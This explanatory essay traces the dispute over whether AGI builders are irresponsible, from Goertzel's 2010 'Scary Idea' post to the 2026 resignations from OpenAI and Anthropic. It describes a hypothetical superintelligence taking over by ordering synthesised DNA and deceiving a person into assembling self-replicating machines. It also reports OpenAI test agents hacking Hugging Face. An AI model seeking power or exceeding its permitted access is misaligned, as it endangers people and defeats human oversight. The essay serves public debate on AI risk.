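# Whether the people building artificial general intelligence are acting irresponsibly, and the dispute over the "Scary Idea"

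## How the dispute began: Goertzel, the Singularity Institute and the "Scary Idea"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable human. Several companies and research groups are trying to build one. Some people who study the consequences believe that such a system would very probably kill everyone, and that its builders are therefore acting irresponsibly. Many of the builders reject both claims. The dispute got its name on 29 October 2010, when the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel published a blog post titled *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel used "Scary Idea" to mean the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He attributed this claim to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine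 Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a research and advocacy organisation associated with the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In this dispute, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction, for example from an asteroid impact, or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A terrible war does not count if the survivors can rebuild.

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because designing AI is itself intellectual work. A system as good at it as its makers could build a better system, which could build a better one in turn, a process called recursive self-improvement. A hard takeoff is when this happens too fast for humans to intervene. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers imagines one starting after his laboratory finishes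 a human-level AI around noon on a Friday and everybody goes out to celebrate without shutting down the computers. He estimates that electronics run a million to 100 million times faster than the brain, although the brain does far more in parallel. If even a millionfold speed advantage carried over in full, the machine could do more than a century of human-pace thinking in an hour.

Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's term for an AGI designed so that its goals stay good for humans, even after it rewrites itself. Researchers now more often speak of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system can be aligned without being Friendly, for example if it pursues the goals of a murderer. Researchers also distinguish safety research, which makes AI systems less dangerous, from capabilities research, which makes them more capable, though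 some work does both.

### Goertzel and the Institute before 2010

Goertzel was already familiar with the Institute's views. In a later essay, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he recalls that Yudkowsky visited his New York company, Webmind, in 2000. Webmind had a 45-person AGI research team around that time, and Yudkowsky hoped to persuade its people to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. He also showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself. Goertzel sees a decades-long contradiction between discouraging others from building AGI and trying to build it. But the two seem compatible, because someone who thinks AGI will be deadly unless its builders start from safety can consistently discourage those who haven't while trying to build it himself.

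Eight years later, in 2008, the Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente together provided the seed funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's code, according to Goertzel's 2010 account. He wrote that he held the title of Director of Research at the Institute while that support lasted. In 2025 he said he had been "Head of Research" there "in the early aughts", which would put the job several years before the funding. The 2010 account is more reliable because he wrote it within about two years of the events, for readers who included people at the Institute, and tied the title to the OpenCog funding, which he dated.

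Goertzel's role was narrower than his title suggested. He wrote in 2010 that the only research he had directed at the Institute was OpenCog. The relationship weakened when Michael Vassar took over from Tyler Emerson as leader. The Institute decided that OpenCog lay outside its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up the title. He was still an adviser when he wrote the post, and he took care to praise the Institute's conferences and to say he had no quarrel with its existence.

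### The comments that provoked the post

Goertzel said he was writing because hostile comments had swamped a recent blog post about his AI project. He did not name the post, but it was almost certainly the one of 10 October 2010, in which he asked what it would take to move quickly towards human-level AGI. He estimated 33 people and about $25 million over five years, or as little as $10 million outside the United States and perhaps $35 million in Silicon Valley. The first goal was an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character that could respond sensibly when someone asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. He said he believed he had a recipe for a human-level thinking machine but lacked the money to build it.

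Readers who thought such a machine would kill everyone would have seen this as an appeal for funds to end the world. Commenters told Goertzel that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing all people, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One wrote that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". This account of the comments comes from Goertzel himself. He thought the writer of the Holocaust comment probably had no direct affiliation with the Institute, but said a number of others had made similar comments, some by private email. The comments are early examples of what may be called blunt warnings, unsoftened public statements that AGI development will probably, or may well, kill everyone.

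### Two wordings of the Scary Idea

Goertzel stated the idea twice in the post, and the statements are not equivalent. He first put it roughly: if he or anyone else "actively trying to build advanced AGI succeeds", they are highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race. A few paragraphs later he gave a more careful version. Progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something closely analogous, is highly likely to lead to that end. (The word "involuntary" matters to him. He would like to become a transhuman being himself, and he would like everyone else to have the option, but he does not want anyone forced.)

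On the first wording, a builder can avoid catastrophe only by failing to build AGI, however careful they are. On the second, a builder who has the right design may go ahead, and it makes sense for an organisation like the Singularity Institute to look for one. Goertzel said that someone who believes the second should stay away from practical AGI projects, publish nothing on the theory of how to build AGI, and work on a design that can be proved safe in advance. He said this was why the Institute's researchers were not doing any practical AGI work.

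In practice, the two wordings differed less than they appear to. In 2010 nobody had published a provably safe design that a real computer could run. Goertzel thought his own GOLEM design came closer than anything the Institute had made public, but it needed an infeasible amount of computing. Anyone then working on practical AGI was therefore condemned under either wording. Goertzel also suspected that such a design is impossible. Anyone who shares that suspicion and accepts the second wording has to conclude that nobody should build AGI at all, because its condition can never be met.

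Goertzel complained that people rarely made clear what they meant by "provably" safe AGI. A mathematical proof applies to a physical machine only through assumptions about the world, so his best guess was that a provably safe AGI is one whose safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that "some responsible party" finds reasonable. He wondered whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Institute itself. The choice matters because whoever judges the assumptions also decides who may build AGI.

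The claim also varies in strength. Both wordings use "highly likely", but later in the same 2010 post the unproven system is "almost sure" to kill everyone, and by 2012 Goertzel was describing the Scary Idea as the claim that it is "almost certain" to do so. Someone who puts the chance at 70 per cent could accept "highly likely" but reject "almost certain".

The same confusion between a conditional and an unconditional claim recurred in 2025, when Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel accused them in an essay of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader objected in a comment that the book's thesis, unlike its title, is limited to systems built with anything remotely like current technologies.

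### Three claims that the dispute runs together

People who argue about the Scary Idea often conflate three claims: that AGI could cause human extinction (the possibility claim), that it probably will (the probability claim), and that the people who build it are blameworthy (the blame claim).

Goertzel fully accepted the possibility claim, agreeing with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that AGI is a potential existential risk and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He rejected the probability claim because he did not accept most of the premises, about fragile human values and hard takeoffs, from which he had reconstructed it. He wrote that showing something frightening is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely. He also rejected the blame claim and half-jokingly turned it on people who hold AGI back out of speculative worry, saying they are "killing my grandma"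 because advanced AGI would help cure disease.

None of these claims implies the next. Going from possibility to probability requires an argument about how AGI systems will turn out. Whether the builders are to blame also depends on what they knew or should have known, what good the technology would do, and whether somebody else would have built it anyway.

Goertzel could be right that AGI will probably not kill everyone and still be wrong to build it, if the remaining chance is too large to impose on other people. We blame a driver who overtakes on a blind bend, even though he will probably meet nobody. To defend building AGI, Goertzel also needs a premise about how much risk is acceptable, and so does anyone who accuses him of irresponsibility because of a small chance of catastrophe.

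Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, while negligence is failing to notice or guard against a risk that one should have noticed. Yudkowsky's complaint was nearer to negligence. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that AGI researchers vividly fear a rival getting there first, or running out of venture capital, but that the deaths of six billion people at their own hands are not real to them "on quite the same level". (He conceded that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking.) He said something similar in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), where he put a reasonable level of concern "way, way beyond" what one could then observe in AI projects. The comparison with the Holocaust is a different accusation, because the Holocaust was deliberate murder, whereas the Scary Idea, in either wording, is about people who cause a catastrophe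 they do not want.

### The reception on LessWrong

The post quickly reached LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality that Yudkowsky had founded and that had close ties to the Institute. Its readers were already divided over the Institute's claims. Earlier in 2010 they had argued at length under the title *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI being the Institute's initials), and some had been pressing for better support for those claims.

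In the thread about the post *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), commenters most persistently asked for one document setting out the case from premises to conclusion. Others answered with links and a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, which did not satisfy the people who had asked. By 31 October, two days after Goertzel published, one of them had decided that no such document existed, which would explain why Goertzel had to reconstruct the argument himself. Another reader found that complaint the oddest thing in the post, because Goertzel's reconstruction matched what the reader had been seeing on LessWrong all along. Both reactions can be right, since a community can share an argument that everyone recognises but nobody has written down in one place.

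Part of the thread was about how people worried about AGI should behave. One critic of the Institute said the evidence was too weak to justify giving people nightmares, asking for most of their money, or leaving Holocaust comparisons on the blogs of AI researchers. A participant more worried about AGI agreed that such comparisons should stop, saying they do not work. Another warned that a campaign to ban AGI research would make "bitter enemies" of the people best able to reduce the risk.

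An exchange about Bostrom shows how easily readers can mistake the possibility claim for the probability claim. Goertzel had named Bostrom, along with the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among the informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea. A reader asked for a reference, and someone produced a paper in which Bostrom urges caution about AGI that is not Friendly. The reply was that Goertzel urges caution too, and that the question was whether Bostrom thought projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race.

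Readers also asked whether the Scary Idea differed from Goertzel's own chief worry, that malicious people would seize early AGI systems. One reader replied with a comparison to nuclear physics. People who fear the misuse of nuclear weapons can try to control who has them. That control would be useless if any nuclear reaction would set the atmosphere on fire, and no one should start one. The Scary Idea is a fear of the second kind, so it applies to anyone who builds AGI, however good their intentions.

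One reader noticed that Goertzel was no longer on the Institute's staff page. The research page, however, still listed two areas of work that, in the reader's judgement, came from his project and involved AGI without Friendly AI. The Institute's followers were now condemning the kind of work that it had supported and still listed on its website.

### The dialogue of 2012

The Institute's fullest reply came from Luke Muehlhauser, who joined in September 2011 and soon became its executive director. He and Goertzel exchanged letters between January and March 2012 and published them as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Much of the dialogue is about how far probability theory can guide the reasoning of a mind with limited computing power, and whether a superintelligence might pursue a goal as stupid as reshaping every molecule into Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser then asked whether the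 2010 post still reflected Goertzel's views, and Goertzel said it did.

Goertzel now explained more clearly that he was annoyed because followers of the Institute, though not its principals, had been telling him it had proved that OpenCog would kill all humans if it succeeded. He said the Institute had not proved this or even made a clear rational argument for it. He would have accepted careful analytical prose that stated its premises, like the philosopher David Chalmers's paper on the Singularity, instead of a mathematical proof. Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the Institute's staff, had promised him a systematic argument after the 2010 post but had not delivered it.

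Muehlhauser instead offered *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a recent paper he had written with Anna Salamon. Goertzel agreed with most of it, but objected that its claims were much weaker than those people from the Institute made in conversation. The paper's boldest claim was that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value". Goertzel had never disputed this possibility claim. He recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI not carefully based on an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. As he remembers it, she then argued only that the risk was not zero and that, with such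 stakes, it was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel thought this retreat dishonest, and said that he had been through the same argument with at least five other people from the Institute. His annoyance is understandable, since he had asked for a defence of the probability claim and got a defence of something weaker. But "better safe than sorry" is an argument in its own right. It goes from the possibility claim directly to a duty of caution, and it needs an answer even from someone who has just won the point about random minds. (The account of the class is his alone, in paraphrase, and Muehlhauser sympathised with him only on the condition that he was remembering it correctly.)

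Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a common intuition without one. Muehlhauser more or less took the third option on the spot. He wrote that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He also planned to write up the arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

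So Goertzel had not invented the view he attacked. The head of the organisation accusing him agreed that no satisfactory version of the argument was in print. That left open whether the view was true, because an argument can be sound before anyone has written it out properly. The admission counts for more against the claim that Goertzel was to blame, because he said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. It is hard to blame him for ignoring an argument nobody had shown him, though easier to blame him for going ahead despite a risk he acknowledged.

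Some of the first LessWrong readers to comment were less conciliatory. One said the exchange had lowered his opinion of how carefully Goertzel thought about AI. Another insisted that the argument for the Scary Idea was simple and direct, and wrote out a version in a few lines. A more patient commenter suggested that people on LessWrong pictured AI as a program that pursues a formal goal, while Goertzel pictured something partly like a person. The commenter added that people on LessWrong tended to assume their view rather than argue for it.

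The people accused of irresponsibility have changed since then. In 2010 Goertzel could not raise a sum that he called "pocket change" for many individuals and institutions, and he expected at most to pay a handful of full-time staff for two years. In 2026 the most important builders are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, and they spend billions of dollars. They have also publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Because they have announced the danger themselves, it is now easier to accuse them of recklessness than of negligence.

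## The charge that building AGI now is irresponsible

The people who accused Goertzel in 2010 seldom set out their reasoning step by step. In its strongest form, and aimed at the frontier developers of 2026, the charge runs like this:

1. Present methods give nobody a reliable way to set the goals of an advanced AI system.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably destroy humanity.
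3. The people now building AGI impose that risk on everyone else, and everyone else has not agreed to it.
4. The builders know this, or should know it.
5. It is wrong to impose so grave a risk on people who have not agreed to it without a very good justification, and the builders have none.
6. So the builders are acting wrongly.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about AI that research could in principle settle, while premise 5 is an ethical claim that no experiment on an AI system could settle. Premises 3 and 4 are partly factual, but they also depend on what counts as agreeing to a risk and how much a builder ought to find out. Two people can therefore agree about everything a superintelligence would do and still disagree about whether its builders are acting irresponsibly.

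The accusers also argue that the companies intend to go beyond AGI to superintelligence. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says the frontier companies aim to build a system much smarter than any human and hope to reach it through AI that improves itself. A company that reliably stopped at AGI might escape the charge.

### Why the builders cannot set the goals

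Yudkowsky defended an early version of the first premise in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He distinguished philosophical failure, which is building the wrong thing, from technical failure, which is misunderstanding the thing one has built. To illustrate technical failure he told a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it then sorted photographs it had never seen without a mistake. The Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. (The story is probably a legend, but the kind of error is real and common.)

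Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and then make that happiness their basic value. Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligence would do if it had been trained on pictures of smiling people. It might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Its builders would have seen nothing wrong during training, because a weak system can only get smiles by making people smile.

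In the same chapter he called neural networks opaque and said their inventors had not been thinking about Friendly AI. Neural networks were one technique among many in 2008, but every leading AI system today is one. Yudkowsky and Soares make the point central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they write that modern AI is "grown, not crafted".

They mean this fairly literally. A language model consists of an enormous quantity of numbers, which start out random. Over trillions of words of text, a program compares the model's guess about the next word with the real one and nudges every number slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. Further training then rewards answers that people like or that solve a problem. The engineers wrote the program that adjusts the numbers and understand it well, but they did not choose the numbers and mostly cannot say what a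 given number does. The system's goal is not written anywhere among them for somebody to read and correct. Similarly, a dog breeder can select for dogs that behave well in the kennel without knowing what in the dogs makes them do so.

Training therefore acts on behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped our ancestors to seek out energy-rich food by giving them a liking for sweetness. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Nobody looking at those ancestors could have told that they were after the taste, because they had no sucralose to choose.

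Some people who do this work at the companies agree that they lack reliable control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Hindustan Times, *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*). His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Both were writing while their employer prepared to sell shares to the public, so neither had an obvious reason to criticize its methods. But they are two people whose job is to look for such problems, and Hubinger, whose statement concerns superintelligence, also thinks that the risk from present models is low.

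The book's claim differs from the demand for proof that Goertzel rejected in 2010. Under that demand, a builder without a provably safe design had to stop, even if nobody could point to anything wrong with the design. Yudkowsky and Soares instead say that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. This puts the burden of evidence on them. A critic could answer by building AI in another way, or by showing that current training reliably determines a system's goals, which would take much less than a mathematical proof. Goertzel's team designed much of OpenCog by hand, so the argument about grown systems applies less well to his project than to those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

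### From wrong goals to extinction

In 2008 Yudkowsky warned against the "giant cheesecake fallacy", which is to assume that a superintelligence will do something because it can. For example, someone might conclude that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them the size of cities, without asking whether it would want to. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence will kill us must also explain why it would. Yudkowsky's explanation is that almost any large goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, and humans use some of both. On his account, a superintelligence could kill people without hating them, because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

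He also described a possible means. The machine works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and uses payment or deception to get one person to mix the vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that can build better ones. The details matter little to his argument that a machine with only an internet connection might still acquire physical power quickly.

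Yudkowsky illustrated how fast with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group ran in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists had needed years to reach that point, but once each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 further neutrons, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Someone who had judged the speed of the reaction by the speed of the research would have been badly wrong, and Yudkowsky thought people made that mistake about AI.

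The 2025 book adds an argument about testing. Engineers usually learn from failure, but the builders of a space probe cannot go up and repair it after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares think the builders of a superintelligence are in a worse position, because methods practised on systems too weak to kill everyone must then work the first time on a system that can. They do not claim to know how such a machine would win. They compare their prediction to saying that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which one can know without tracking any of its molecules.

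Developers without reliable control of an AGI could still give it the right goals by chance, so the argument needs a further reason to expect wrong ones. Salamon's random mind was an attempt to supply that reason, but nobody was proposing to build a random mind. The argument about training is better because it is about minds that people do build. It still has to show that the goals that survive training will mostly be fatal to humans, rather than odd, harmless, or roughly what the trainers wanted. The comparison with sweetness gives this only limited support, because people who like sucralose still eat food.

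Many insiders accept something weaker than the second premise. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, which is a long way from "probably". Critics can still make the charge by replacing "would probably destroy humanity" with "might well destroy humanity", and that version has far more supporters. But it is more of an ethical argument, because they have to explain why a risk of that size is too much to impose.

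### Risk without consent

NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus devotes 94 of its 335 pages to warnings, including one that AI could threaten human existence. An investor can read those warnings and decide not to buy shares, but a farmer in Kenya who never bought any would die in the same catastrophe without having been asked whether he accepted the risk.

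Imposing a risk on people without asking them is not always wrong. Every driver does it, but drivers expose each other to roughly equal risks, they all use the roads, and most of them can vote out the government that makes the rules. Defenders of AGI can make part of this argument, since a cure for cancer would help people who never asked for AGI. Their case for political consent is weaker. President Trump wants American companies to press ahead, but the Cyprus Mail reported in September 2026 that he also calls the alarm about AI a "hoax". If he approves of the work because he thinks there is no danger, he has not accepted the danger on anybody's behalf. He also does not govern most of the people exposed to it.

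The public also sees very little of what goes on inside the companies, and people can hardly agree to a risk they don't know about. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems, or set off runaway self-improvement, without anyone outside knowing.

### The charge from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with everyone's lives, and he said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling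 with our lives'* (2026).

He criticized the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, people at Anthropic understand the stakes very well but think they must build AGI first because nobody else will act responsibly. He called Anthropic's reasoning a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program). This is partly a complaint about consent, since he would object even if the people taking the gamble were wise.

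Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic but better evidence of what people there believe, especially since Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was "correct" about the danger. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more worried.

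Some sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He still owned equity in OpenAI. By November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*.

Coxon told CNN that today's models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart us, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The builders could therefore say that they have done nothing wrong yet and will stop when the systems become dangerous. Coxon would have to answer that they are already making it harder to stop. If each company believes that it must win, it will have the same reason to continue next year, with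 more money at stake and less time to think. The people this race puts at risk can fairly object to it before anyone is hurt.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon did not say what people should do. He mainly appealed to other researchers, asking them to consider whether to "put [their] head down" or call for different conditions. But he also supported agreements between American companies to slow down, and said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

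Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's posts became news, to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He had planned to explain himself later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it immediately. He agrees that the companies are on course to impose an unprecedented risk on society. He mostly blames competition, which he says leads every company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

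Benton's remedies are more modest than Coxon's ban. He would count it as a possible win if progress continued at today's pace instead of speeding up. He wants companies to report accidents and near-misses, disclose how close they are to AI that improves itself, and let outsiders check whether they keep to adequate safety plans. He points out that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back might break antitrust law. Benton objects to building AGI hastily and without outside scrutiny, which is compatible with thinking that somebody may build it one day under proper supervision.

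Neither company immediately answered requests for comment on Coxon's posts. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* reports second-hand that an Anthropic spokesperson later said the company had long been open about the benefits and risks of AI and was building strong safeguards into its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller response on 12 September, in an essay of nearly 4,000 words that called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him on letting outside firms examine their systems. Both men thus accepted much of what their critics said about the danger and the pace. They could do so without accepting that they were acting irresponsibly, since a company that would like everyone to slow down may still think it is justified in moving fast while others do.

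More people left in the autumn, including David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models. He resigned and wrote an essay for *The Atlantic*. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he compared the company unfavourably with nuclear power stations and busy airports, which have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one human error does not lead to disaster. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) highlights his statement that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Trial and error works well for most software, but it would be fatal for superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

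Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, wrote an open letter in November, about three months after resigning. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. He left in part because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

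These departures show that informed people can come to accept the charge even at a personal sacrifice, but not how many of their colleagues accept it. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) lists eleven people who left with public criticism before Coxon did, ten of them from OpenAI. One of the ten was a founder of Anthropic, and another left over a deal with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has since urged both OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, also quit Google DeepMind over military contracts. These companies employ thousands of people, and those who are content to stay usually don't say so publicly.

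### Recklessness, negligence and three researchers

Coxon's contrast between the two companies closely matches the distinction between negligence and recklessness. If many people at OpenAI have never grasped the danger, they could be accused of negligence, while people at Anthropic who have grasped it and build anyway could be accused of recklessness. The American Law Institute's 1962 Model Penal Code, written as a model for state criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Under that definition, a person can be reckless even if the harm is less likely than not.

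Imagine three people at one company. The first trains large models and thinks that talk of extinction is science fiction. He cannot be reckless about a danger he does not believe in. He is at most negligent, and only if a reasonable person in his place would have seen the danger. Careful people are often mistaken, so a mistake alone does not make him negligent.

How a sceptic formed his opinion also matters. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. The owner doubts that the ship is safe, but he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and talks himself into sincere confidence. When it sinks, he collects the insurance. Clifford held that the owner was guilty of the passengers' deaths despite his sincerity, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. A sceptic who has studied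 the arguments and found a flaw is in a different position from one who has never examined them and has a financial incentive not to. His denial also has to be nearly complete. If he says that the chance of extinction is "only" 2 per cent, he acknowledges a risk and has to justify it like anybody else.

The second person does the same work but puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, so she cannot plead ignorance. Whether she is reckless depends on her reasons. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to it. The people the researcher endangers have not agreed, and most of them are not dying, so she needs a different justification. She will probably say that someone worse would build AGI in her place. If this is false, or does not justify a risk of this size, she is reckless even if the danger troubles her.

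She can also be negligent in examining her own excuse. Zarkesh writes that people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. In his account, the case for Anthropic staying ahead depends on its rivals being untrustworthy, so a more charitable view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's staff less comfortable with their work. He writes that he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Coxon, who sometimes noticed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, seems to have seen the same thing. So a person can be clear about the danger and still resemble Clifford's shipowner, because she has talked herself into believing that she is the right person to run the risk.

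The third person at the company works only on safety. He may be as frightened as his colleague, but if his work makes a catastrophe less likely, the charge does not apply to it. Joe Carlsmith is a real example of someone who took such a job knowing the risks. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it investigating how dangerous advanced AI might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he is joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

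The safety researcher's position is fully justified only if his work reduces the risk, which may be hard for him to know. A model that follows instructions better is safer in some ways, but it also sells better, which pays for the next model. His presence may also reassure colleagues or regulators who ought to stay worried. Benton evidently concluded that he could do more good by checking the companies from outside. Hubinger, who once managed him, has stayed and says publicly that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence. Both courses seem defensible, because each man is trying to reduce the danger and is open about it.

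This way of sorting people exposes the company whose staff have thought hardest about extinction to the graver charge. It also seems to let a company improve its moral position by hiring people who never think about extinction, which cannot be right. Treating deliberate ignorance as no better than knowledge, which is roughly Clifford's view, avoids this problem. Candour also has value in itself. Hubinger made himself easier to accuse by publishing his post, but he gave the public information it needed.

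### How blame divides

Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, and nearly all of them can truly say that it would exist without them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to the outcome that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for it.

Derek Parfit attacked the excuse behind it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit thought each of them was still acting wrongly, because each knowingly joins the others in causing terrible suffering.

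Blame also does not shrink just because more people share it. If two men push an occupied car off a cliff, each has committed a whole murder. Even if blame were divided equally, each person could still bear a good deal of it. Suppose 10,000 people contribute equally to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Each one's share is a chance of one in 100,000, which comes to 80,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

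The people building AGI do not all contribute equally. An executive can postpone a training run, whereas an engineer who refuses to work on it may delay it only briefly. If Marks is right that worry increases with seniority, the people with the most control are also the most aware of the danger, and the charge of recklessness applies most strongly to them. Executives answer that competition leaves them little choice. Benton partly agrees, because he thinks every company is caught in the race. To that extent, some of the blame belongs to governments, which could set rules for all the companies at once. But companies under pressure still have a choice, and Benton insists that "this is technology that we are choosing to build".

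Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that each company should set its own pace, because companies face heavy liability if their models do harm and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. This may well be true of ordinary accidents, but it does not help with extinction, because no one would be left to sue or pay damages.

Individual employees have little power, but they have more as a group. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Wiblin argues that companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as the bad guys and become hard to keep or replace. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. An engineer who thinks the risk is unjustified, and who could sign such a letter or find other work, cannot excuse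 herself by saying that her resignation would change nothing. Her responsibility may be smaller than her chief executive's, but she still has some.

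## The reply that the danger is overstated and experiment is the responsible course

The charge against the builders depends on the danger being large. Goertzel thinks the danger is real but overstated, and that the best way to find out how large it is is to build early AGI systems and study them. If he is right, a builder who goes ahead carefully is acting as a responsible scientist should.

### The four premises of the Scary Idea

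Goertzel had found no written argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together from conversations and online material. In the 2010 post, which IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) also carried, he listed four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little or no respect for them.
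3. Once AGI reaches a certain level a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved Friendly will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He granted that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises, but he doubted all of them to some degree, the last three much more than the first.

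He called the first premise "reasonably plausible" but was by no means convinced. He thought a mind that understood the real world well enough might come to feel connected with the universe and so be reluctant to crush other beings, though he was no more certain of this than of its opposite.

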